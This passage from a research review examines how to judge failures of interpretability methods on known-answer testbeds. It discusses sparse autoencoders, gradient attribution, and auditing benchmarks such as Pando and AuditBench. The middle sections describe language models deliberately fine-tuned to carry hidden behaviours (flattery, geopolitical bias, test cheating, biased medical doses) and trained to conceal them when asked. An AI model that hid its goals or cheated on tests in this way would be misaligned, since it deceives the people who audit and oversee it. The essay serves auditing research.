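Korznikov and colleagues originally put TopK's success in an appendix and called it an artifact of the simplified setting. They noted that frozen versions of TopK score nearly as well as the trained version on Gemma, which is a good reason to doubt that the success carries over to language models. But if the setting is artificial enough to discount TopK's success, the other designs' failures in it are also weaker evidence about language models.

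Researchers could separate the two readings of the frozen baselines by training the baselines on synthetic activations. A Frozen Decoder's directions are random, so it can't recover the true ones. If its sparse probing score still matches that of a trained SAE that has recovered most of them, the metric is at fault. If it scores lower than the trained SAE on the synthetic activations but not on Gemma, the more likely explanation is that the SAEs on Gemma have learned little that a random dictionary doesn't provide.

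## Language models fine-tuned to follow a known hidden rule

Artificial activations are built from a fully known set of features, but they don't come from a language model. To test methods on something closer to the networks they care about, researchers can fine-tune (further train) a real language model on examples that follow a rule they choose. The model keeps the size and disorder of a natural network, and the rule provides ground truth for its behavior. The rule doesn't provide ground truth for the model's inner workings, which researchers do have for models trained to match a compiled circuit.

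Safety researchers call these fine-tuned models "model organisms". Many of them hope that interpretability will expose models that conceal their goals, but they have few real cases with a known answer, so they plant behaviors to practice on. If the model admits to the behavior when asked, an interpretability method can seem to succeed even though a plain question would have worked just as well.

### Decision trees in a small language model

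*Pando* addresses this danger by controlling the explanations the models give for their answers. All 720 models started as Gemma-2-2B-instruct, the chat version of the small Google model used in the sparse autoencoder tests. Each model is given ten labeled fields, such as a car's brand, color, condition and price, and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy the car. The answer follows a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4, and a tree of depth d uses exactly d of the ten fields. The team trained 20 models for every combination of depth, scenario (cars, movies or policy violations) and type of explanation, and kept only models that were more than 95% accurate.

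A third of the models learned to add a true explanation to their answers, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give a false one, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real tree. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

For every method, GPT-5.1 then received the same ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers. For most methods, it also received the output of one interpretability tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the answers to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of these predictions that matched the fine-tuned model's answers.

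Two of the tools use gradients. If Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and eₜ is the vector that represents token t, the plain gradient method gives the token an importance of

‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

and adds up the tokens of each field. RelP does the same with a modified backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into words with the model's own output layer. The SAE tool lists latents with their descriptions, and circuit tracing maps how similar units influence one another.

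| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

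When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise RelP did best, and the plain gradient also beat the examples alone. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing never beat the examples alone by more than half a point. These results are averages across depths. The methods differed mostly at depths 2 and 3, because nearly every method succeeded at depth 1 and none exceeded 61% at depth 4. At depth 2, RelP reached 90.4% and the examples alone reached 83.9%.

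Part of the gradient methods' lead may reflect how well GPT-5.1 used the examples. The team also wrote a simple program that samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among the rest. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, about as well as the plain gradient. The program had the advantage of being built for rules that are trees, but its score shows that GPT-5.1 left some of the information in the examples unused. A tool can therefore beat the examples-only baseline without providing any information beyond what the examples contain.

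The fields mentioned in the inferred rule show more clearly that the gradients added information about the models. On models without explanations, the F1 for naming the right fields was 78% with RelP and 74% with the plain gradient, compared with 68% for the voting program and 62% for GPT-5.1 with the examples alone.

### What the tools measured

To find out why the other tools failed, the team converted each tool's output into an importance score for every field and analyzed what made the scores vary. This analysis covered 80 car-buying models and the five binary fields.

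| Tool | Variance explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active latents | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the gradient methods' scores depended much on whether a field mattered to the decision. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, and would have been similar for a model with a different rule.

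One of the models, for example, answers yes to every used car. Given a used BMW, RelP ranked the car's condition first, narrowly ahead of its price. The logit lens showed the word "yes" in the middle layers, which GPT-5.1 already had from the model's answer. One version of the SAE tool listed latents for BMWs and car models, which are active because the text describes a BMW, whatever rule the model follows.

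The SAE rows are harder to interpret than the others because the importance scores count only latents whose written descriptions mention the field. The descriptions of the latents chosen by gradient almost never mentioned it. A latent could track the decision and still score zero because its description is poor. The analysis explains why GPT-5.1 got nothing useful from the tool, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the latents or their descriptions.

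### How much the failures prove

The ground truth in *Pando* is reliable. The team checked which fields a model uses by changing each field separately 10,000 times and recording whether the answer changed. This recovered the fields of the planted trees. RelP is a positive control because it found relevant information in the same models on the same ten inputs. Poor presentation is also unlikely to explain the SAE results, because the team tried five ways of selecting SAE latents, and none did much better than the rest. They also had Claude Code test 78 versions of the procedure over about 25 hours, at a cost of about $600. The best version was one or two points more accurate than RelP, and Claude Code found no use for SAE latents.

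A more serious objection is that the team used SAEs from a public collection trained on the original Gemma and did not retrain them on the fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning gave the model a new direction for "this car meets the rule", these SAEs would have no latent for it. The team avoided retraining mainly because of the cost and to keep the comparison fair. They also worried that training an SAE on relevant inputs would in effect give it extra examples of the rule, but researchers could address this by giving every method the same extra examples.

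The testbed also suits gradient methods unusually well. Each field occupies its own few tokens, so adding up token scores gives exactly the quantity the test requires. A rule about whether a request sounds sincere would have no such tokens. The gains of gradient methods may therefore not carry over to real audits, whose targets rarely correspond so neatly to specific tokens. This is one reason the team trusts its negative results more than its positive ones. The other is the easy-case argument, which applies because the setting is so clean and favorable.

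That argument is convincing for gradients but less so for SAEs, because the testbed isn't favorable to an SAE trained on a different version of the model. The failure is strong evidence that ready-made SAEs don't help predict a fine-tuned model's decisions, but much weaker evidence about SAEs trained on the model under study.

Fine-tuning may also have damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car-buying models without explanations and found that their chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma's and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and recovered much of the loss. They ran nine tools on both sets of models. The logit lens improved most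 on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most, and changes in such measures explained about a quarter of the variation in its results.

This suggests that damage to the models caused some of the logit lens's failure, although a correlation doesn't show that the tool would beat the baseline on undamaged models. *Pando*'s test of mixing other text into the training data also hints at this. With ordinary web text, the logit lens scored 82.8% and the examples alone 78.4%. With chat data, the logit lens scored slightly below the examples alone. Each result comes from only 60 models, so the lead with web text may be due to chance.

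### Fourteen hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted behaviors that resemble what an auditor might look for, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. It has four versions of each of 14 behaviors, for a total of 56 models. All are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 35 times the size of the model in *Pando*.

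The four versions combine two ways to plant a behavior with two ways to hide it. The team trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behavior and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then disclosed the behavior when asked, so the team trained them not to, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a stricter method that also penalizes disclosure.

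The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior. The team ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
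| Making the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the first three rows, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

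Tools that use the model's internals helped with only some models. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and then on evasive answers. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and evasive answers, and slightly lowered success for models trained with KTO. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which SAEs clearly helped. The investigator found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents. But the team had tuned its tools, including the filter that selects the latents, on 12 models including this one, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be on a model not used for tuning.

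Some failures came from the investigator rather than the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE output included latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Steering toward honesty did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A low score shows that a tool did not help this investigator, but a more capable investigator might do better with the same output.

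The ground truth is also less certain than in *Pando*. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with the benchmark, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their behavior in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Some of the other six may have a real but subtle behavior. The scores above come from the Llama models, which all showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama, but anyone who tests a tool on the Qwen models should first check that the behavior is present.

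### Unequal budgets

*Pando* objects that *AuditBench* didn't give its tools equal opportunities. Petri held about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model, and the investigator could read the 50 most suspicious. The SAE tool, by contrast, returned latents from a fixed set of 50 general prompts.

The number of prompts matters for behaviors that need a trigger. If one prompt in a hundred triggers the behavior, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 prompts will trigger it, but only a 4% chance with 318 prompts. People want tools that read activations partly because such tools might detect a behavior even when it isn't active. But the test would be more informative if it also showed what the SAE found when the behavior was active.

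The objection applies better to the three tools that did best than to Petri, which scored below chat alone despite its large budget. Each call to one of those three could send 100 new prompts, the investigator could choose the prompts to test its current hypothesis, and the tools' output did not count toward the 25,000-token limit. An SAE tool with the same freedom might have scored higher.

Whether the budgets should be equal depends on the claim being tested. An auditor choosing between today's tools can use the published scores directly, since an auditor can easily generate more than 50 prompts. The scores are poor evidence that activations contain less information than conversations, because testing that claim requires giving every method the same inputs. *Pando* does this, and its SAEs and logit lens failed too. However, the two failures are not fully independent, because both tests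 used ready-made SAEs trained before the behavior was planted.

### Readable traces of narrow training

Planted behaviors can also be too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked at 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The team had trained 20 of them to believe false facts, for example about baking, and other researchers had trained the rest, some of them to give risky financial advice. The team ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly taken from the web, and computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

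δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before),

where hⱼ is the activation at token j in the middle layer.

The differences were related to baking or finance even though the texts were about neither. When the team translated δⱼ for a baking model into words, "culinary" was among the top results. Adding a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data.

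An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to activations. Both agents did worse on the finer details, with the first getting a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

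The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by shifting all its activations a little toward baking. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation on a text x by c + r(x), where c is this constant shift and r(x) varies from text to text and averages zero. Averaging the change over thousands of texts then leaves only c.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the original model's activation only along δⱼ. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three got better at predicting web text, so the shift had been hurting their predictions there. For the third, the effect on web text was no different from that of unrelated directions.

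A constant shift toward baking worsens a model's predictions when many of the training documents are about something else, so the team mixed web text into the training data. Adding one web text for every ten planted documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially the smallest Llama.

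Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method did read the narrowly trained models correctly, but it relied on a shift that a model with a naturally acquired goal may not have, so the 91% is limited evidence that the method would work on such a model. In the earlier notation, narrow training raises u, the probability that an unsuitable method passes. A tool that can only report the main subject of a small training set will do well on narrowly trained models but be useless for finding a goal that emerged during broad training.

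The results of Sheshadri and colleagues fit this pattern, since internal tools helped most on models trained on documents about a single behavior. But traces in the activations can't fully explain this, because the prompting tools also did best on models trained on documents.

### The same behavior, trained differently

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behavior stays the same. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk were about equally strong. They then applied four interpretability methods, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

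The results varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and no training method consistently made quirks the easiest to identify. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation. Quirks were particularly hard to identify in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in models trained directly.

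Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy, which fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but in their experiment mixing also weakened the planted facts, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirks equally strong. Some of the earlier drop may therefore have come from weaker behavior rather than better hiding. The methods also differ, and the logit lens, which is closer to the technique Minder and colleagues used, tended to reveal less in the mixed models.

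When mixing in unrelated text hides a trace from one method, another may still find it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores for each word instead of their activations. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio of unrelated to planted text tested, up to two to one.

Narrow training does not always leave such a trace. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients, in Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model. They trained it only to pick answers to multiple-choice questions and found almost no readable trace in the activations, even without mixing in chat data. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons, so they advise against it unless there is another reason to do it. Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original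 models worked better. In one model, an average of 80% fine-tuned and 20% original weights preserved the bias and brought the model's other behavior closer to the original's.

A tool that has succeeded only on models from one training method may therefore owe its success to that method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing the tool on several versions of the same behavior, including models that learned by imitation, while keeping the strength of the behavior equal. A tool that passes all these tests has still only found behaviors that someone planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether success on planted behaviors carries over to behaviors that arise naturally. It tests tools on natural behaviors instead, measuring how much each tool helps another model predict what the target model will do.

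## How to tell a fault of the testbed from a fault of the method

Almost every failure described so far could be the fault of either the method or the testbed. The table compares the main cases and gives the check that best distinguishes between the two. "Still to do" marks a useful check that the researchers did not report.

| Testbed and source of the answer | What failed | Explanation that blames the testbed | Most telling check | Verdict |
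| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microprocessor; its wiring diagram | Lesions and tuning curves gave no account of how the chip works | A chip isn't a brain, and a game uses many parts at once | Still to do: repeat the lesions while controlling which code runs | Strong against naive readings of lesions, open for brains |
| Image classifier with random weights; nothing learned to find | Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed | The right map may be the same for both networks | In a trained network, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were also nearly the same | Method, for claims about why the network chose a class |
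| The same | Integrated Gradients gave similar maps without signs | Black pixels tie for last place | With signs, the correlation fell to zero | Scoring, though the unsigned picture is unreliable |
| Image classifier trained on a watermark; its accuracy on random labels | The gradient gave the watermark too little weight | Tiny background effects add up without signs | Still to do: change only the background and compare the effect with the map | Open |
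| Image classifier with weights set by hand | Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline | The baseline didn't suit the images | It passed with the true background as baseline | Method, with a black baseline |
| Transformers compiled from programs | ACDC missed edges when it used corrupted activations | Some components respond only to position | ACDC found both circuits exactly when it used zeros | Method, in that setting |
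| InterpBench; training that copies a compiled circuit | Plain edge attribution patching ranked edges badly | The models have tiny gradients | The version with integrated gradients did well | Depends on the claim (see below) |
| FIND; functions that researchers defined | GPT-4 described concepts poorly | It had to guess which words to try | Ten supplied inputs raised its score from 0.56 to 0.89 | GPT-4's choice of inputs, not its reading of results |
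| Published circuits in language models | An agent disagreed with the label "previous token" | The label may be wrong | On ordinary text, the head favored the previous token in only 42% of cases | Answer key doubtful |
| Units with a known concept | Recall did not penalize descriptions that were too broad | The labels may be wrong | None needed: adding labels can never lower recall | Method |
| Artificial activations; 3,200 chosen directions | Three SAE designs found almost no features | The features are too crowded | TopK found 99.9% of them | Method, as trained |
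| Language models with random weights | SAE latents scored as well as on trained models | Trivial latents are easy to describe | Most latents responded to only a few tokens | The score, not the SAEs |
| Pando; decision trees planted by fine-tuning | SAEs did not help to predict answers | The SAEs came from the model before fine-tuning | RelP helped. Still to do: retrain the SAEs | Ready-made SAEs fail, retrained ones open |

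The same testbed can be fair to one method and unfair to another. The randomized image classifier exposed a real fault in Guided Backpropagation, while the bad result for Integrated Gradients came mostly from dropping the signs. Researchers therefore can't certify a testbed once and then trust every result from it. They have to ask about each failure separately, and each assumption behind the test suggests a question:

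- Does the network really use the listed answer, and is that the only right answer?
- Does any method succeed on the testbed under the same scoring?
- Does the score separate right answers from wrong ones and from noise?
- Does the failure persist when one feature of the testbed changes?
- Is there a known mechanism that would produce the failure?
- Did the testers use the method as its authors intend?
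- Does the claim made for the method cover this kind of system?

### Is the listed answer right?

An answer key can be wrong even if researchers trained the network to match it. Before Gupta and colleagues added their strictness loss, many components outside the listed circuit affected the output, so a method that correctly returned them would have lost points.

A network can also have more than one right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which the input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. With B set to zero, A alone still gives the right output every time, and the same is true of B with A set to zero. A method that returns B would fail against a key that lists A, although both circuits reproduce the network's behavior. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same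 size.

More interventions help distinguish these circuits. If X is 0 and testers set A to 1, the network's output changes to 1, which a circuit containing only B can't predict. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways, but testers can still run the same interventions on the method's answer and the listed answer. If both predict the results equally well, the disagreement between them is not evidence against the method.

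### Can anything succeed, and would the score show it?

The published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) shows why a positive control matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that different ways of corrupting the activations and measuring the output find different sets of the circuit's attention heads, and none finds them all. A method could therefore miss a head because the method is faulty, because there is a redundant pathway, or because the published circuit is wrong.

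A positive control is most useful if it closely resembles the method that failed. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they choose active latents, so TopK's success on the 3,200 directions makes it unlikely that the testbed caused BatchTopK's failure. A classifier trained with the correct labels is a weaker control, because its success would show only that the activations contain the information.

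Testers should also check the score on wrong answers, because methods rarely return a perfect answer. On one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues found that the faithfulness score never ranked an altered circuit above the true one. But when they compared two altered circuits of equal size, it ranked the worse one higher in 4.5% to 18.2% of pairs, depending on how they replaced the activations outside the circuit. On four language-model tasks, it also ranked the worse of two circuits found by real methods higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

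Noise in the measurements can make a sound prediction look like a failure. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) studied an edit to attention heads. A head's output is a weighted sum of "value vectors" from the current token and earlier ones, and the edit removes the part of the output that points along the current token's own value vector. They tested whether the alignment between the output and that vector predicts how much the edit changes a model's loss. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the correlation was only 0.15.

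To test whether noise explained the low correlation between the heads' alignments and the effects of the edit, they measured both on two separate halves of the text. The alignments correlated at 0.99 between the halves, but the effects correlated at only 0.42. Dividing the observed correlation between alignment and effect by √(0.99 × 0.42), or about 0.65, raises it to 0.23. They treat this as a rough diagnostic, not an estimate of the true correlation. In Pythia-410M the observed correlation was −0.03, and the same correction didn't change it. Noise may therefore hide part of a relationship in the smaller model, but it doesn't explain why the larger model shows none.

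### Changing the testbed and explaining the failure

Changing one feature of a testbed can cast doubt on a result that looked secure. The logit lens failed in the main *Pando* experiment but came out ahead on the models trained partly on web text. That lead may be due to chance, but we should still trust the failure less than if the logit lens had failed in both settings.

Knowing what caused a failure shows where else to expect it. Recall can't penalize overly broad descriptions on any network, because its formula counts only the inputs that activate the unit, so the fault is in the method. The cause can also lie in the testbed, as with the compiled components that respond only to position.

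A method can also fail because the testers used it wrongly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced edge attribution patching, warns that the method can't work if the gradient is zero. Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence as the measure for ACDC. The KL divergence between an unaltered network's output and itself is zero. This is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. A tester who used KL divergence for both ACDC and edge attribution patching, for fairness, would conclude that edge attribution patching fails on every network. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version with integrated gradients that can use KL divergence, because it averages gradients over points away from this minimum.

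Finally, the claim may concern something the test didn't measure. The experiments in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, for instance, tested which units a network uses, not what a probe can read from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four kinds of failure: this kind of mismatch, several explanations that fit equally well, a type of explanation too limited to fit at all, and sampling error, which is the only one that more data helps with.

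### Could something cheaper have passed?

Passes need the same scrutiny as failures, and the dead-salmon study is the best-known warning. Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented it at the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009, according to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), and they report the numbers in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*.

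A typical scan contains about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers test each one for activity. With a significance threshold of 0.001, about 130 voxels would look active by chance. In the salmon, a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters in the brain cavity and another region in the spinal column appeared active. Two standard corrections for multiple tests removed both, even at much looser thresholds. Published studies often skipped such corrections, as did 67 of the 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008.

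*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with B randomized copies of a network into a significance test. The p-value is

(1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A classifier that reads the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it did not do significantly better at any layer than it did on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

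What a pass means depends on what the researchers randomize. In another experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. This time they randomized the copies' layers but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. The model's trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so this pass is evidence that the later layers add something. A comparison with fully random copies could not have shown that, because the trained word vectors alone might have beaten those copies.

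Basavaraj and Kumar used two controls of this kind. The first compared how strongly attention heads' outputs aligned with the current token's value vector and with that of a randomly chosen earlier token. Across nine models, alignment with the random token was 48% to 63% as strong, so strong alignment with the current token is only weak evidence that this part of the output is special. For the second, they trained some small models from scratch with the edit and others with an edit along an arbitrary fixed direction. Over eight matched runs, the real edit lowered the loss by 0.003, while the arbitrary one made no detectable difference. The benefit was tiny but depended on the chosen direction, so the pass held up under this control.

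Randomized copies can't rule out every shortcut to passing, so some shortcuts need other controls, such as an edge detector for saliency maps, swapped results for an agent that may have memorized a circuit, or unrelated training text for models whose training leaves easily detected traces. In each case, the aim is to find the simplest procedure that might pass without doing what the method is supposed to do, then test it or block it.

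### When a failure is decisive

A failure is decisive against a particular claim if four conditions hold:

- The claim covers the testbed, and the testers used the method as its authors intend.
- Interventions or a proof confirm the listed answer at the points where the method got it wrong.
- Another method succeeds under the same scoring, or a proof shows that this one has to fail.
- The best explanation that blames the testbed has failed a test of its own, or blames a property that the claim covers.

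A method's failure can refute a general claim even if nobody knows why the method failed. But before researchers predict the same failure elsewhere, they need to know the cause or test more systems.

Recall meets all four conditions for the claim that it penalizes overly broad descriptions. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline meets them for the claim that this baseline works on any image classifier. For BatchTopK, the last condition is still in doubt because different training settings might have let it find the features.

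The failure of plain edge attribution patching on InterpBench is harder to judge. The version with integrated gradients serves as a positive control, but Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the models' small gradients caused the plain version to fail.

There are independent reasons to take the explanation seriously. *Beyond Patching* describes flat regions of the loss as a known weakness of plain edge patching, and *AtP* (2024) found a similar problem inside attention heads. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 points higher. The first token's share of the attention is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995. If an intervention lowers that lead by 20 points, nearly all the attention moves to the second token. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.000045 per point, so the linear estimate of the change is 0.0009, while the actual change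 is almost 1.

*AtP* avoids this by computing the change in attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The same correction could help locate the problem on InterpBench. If it fixed plain patching there, saturated attention would be the likely cause. If not, the flatness might lie closer to the output, where the models are almost certain of their answers.

The small gradients are a peculiarity of the testbed, but failing when gradients are small is a weakness of the method. The failure is therefore close to decisive against the claim that plain edge patching works on any transformer, since that claim covers transformers with small gradients. The remaining doubt is that the answer key's lists of edges may be incomplete. The failure is not decisive against the claim that plain edge patching works on language models, which has to be tested on language models.

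That evidence is mixed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a diagnostic to flag components whose linear estimates need correcting. The diagnostic flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting their estimates reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively. So the linear estimate has faults in language models too. The correction uses second derivatives, which would not fix the estimate for a badly saturated head. In the example above, it would raise the estimate only from 0.0009 to about 0.01.

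*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested edge patching, both plain and with integrated gradients, against circuits that people had found by hand. The two versions recovered the edges of the IOI circuit about equally well, but the one with integrated gradients did better on a year-completion task. In the paper that introduced it, plain patching beat ACDC on circuits found by hand. *MIB*, which includes pretrained language models, also found attribution methods to be among the best at locating circuits. On InterpBench, however, ACDC was far ahead of plain patching.

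The InterpBench results correctly showed that integrated gradients are the safer choice, but they are a poor guide to how plain patching compares with ACDC on language models. Plain patching's failure on the testbed reflects a real fault that researchers know how to reduce, but the method is still useful for some purposes.

### When every failure has an excuse

A method's defenders can also use the seven questions to excuse a real failure. If each question had an independent 20% chance of yielding a plausible objection to the test even when the method is unsound, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%.

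*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) discusses an excuse that sounded weak but turned out to be right. Prout's theory held that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but Stas measured chlorine's as 35.5. A defender of Prout could only reply that the chlorine was not pure, although chemists had applied every purification procedure they had.

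Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atoms, about 76% with a weight near 35 and 24% with a weight near 37, which average 35.5. The two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so repeating the usual purification would never have revealed the mixture. Similarly, running more methods against an incomplete list of edges will not reveal which edges are missing, so testers have to intervene on the network to find them.

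Lakatos concludes that an experiment can only expose a conflict between the theory under test and the theories that scientists use to interpret the result. In a known-answer test, scientists interpret the result using the answer key and the score. Lakatos advises them to try revising one side, then the other, then both, and to keep the version that leads to the most new predictions that come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a series of revisions progressive if each predicts something new and some of these predictions succeed, and degenerating otherwise.

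By this standard, Yona and Greenfeld's defense of Guided Backpropagation was partly progressive. They blamed the tasks in the randomization test, which implied that the maps of trained and random networks would differ on suitable tasks, and they did. But the defense doesn't explain why the maps are so similar for different classes, so it supports only a weaker claim about the method.

The explanation based on small gradients predicts that plain patching will do better on models with less training. This is its clearest test, and it has not been run yet. Gupta and colleagues already knew that plain patching had failed and that integrated gradients had done well, so neither result counts as a new prediction. If plain patching doesn't improve and defenders of the explanation then blame some other peculiarity of InterpBench, their defense will have started to degenerate into explaining away failures.

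Lakatos, however, sets no point at which to stop defending a method, because he thought that a degenerating line of research could recover. Someone who has to decide whether to rely on the method needs such a point. Lakatos attributes a suitable rule to Popper, that intellectual honesty means a person specifying the conditions under which they would give up their position.

Before a known-answer test, researchers can write down the claim, the method's settings, the pass mark and the interventions that will check the answer key. They can also name a positive control and agree to disregard the test's result if the control fails. These steps protect a sound method from being blamed for a bad testbed, and they stop its defenders from choosing an excuse after seeing the results. Basavaraj and Kumar, for example, registered in advance that their main comparison would be between the arbitrary edit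 and no edit.

Their other results show how much a team without such commitments could change the number it reports by choosing the procedure afterwards. In an earlier run on Pythia-160M, one measure of alignment had a correlation of 0.49 with the effect of the edit. After they made several changes to the procedure, the correlation was 0.19, and they can't tell which change was responsible.

Researchers can't foresee every fault in a testbed. If they discover one after the test, they can reasonably discard the result, but the method still has to succeed on a repaired testbed. This applies both to failures and to passes that turn out to have depended on a shortcut. To prevent an endless series of repairs, they can agree at the start how many repaired testbeds the method may fail on before they drop the claim that it works.
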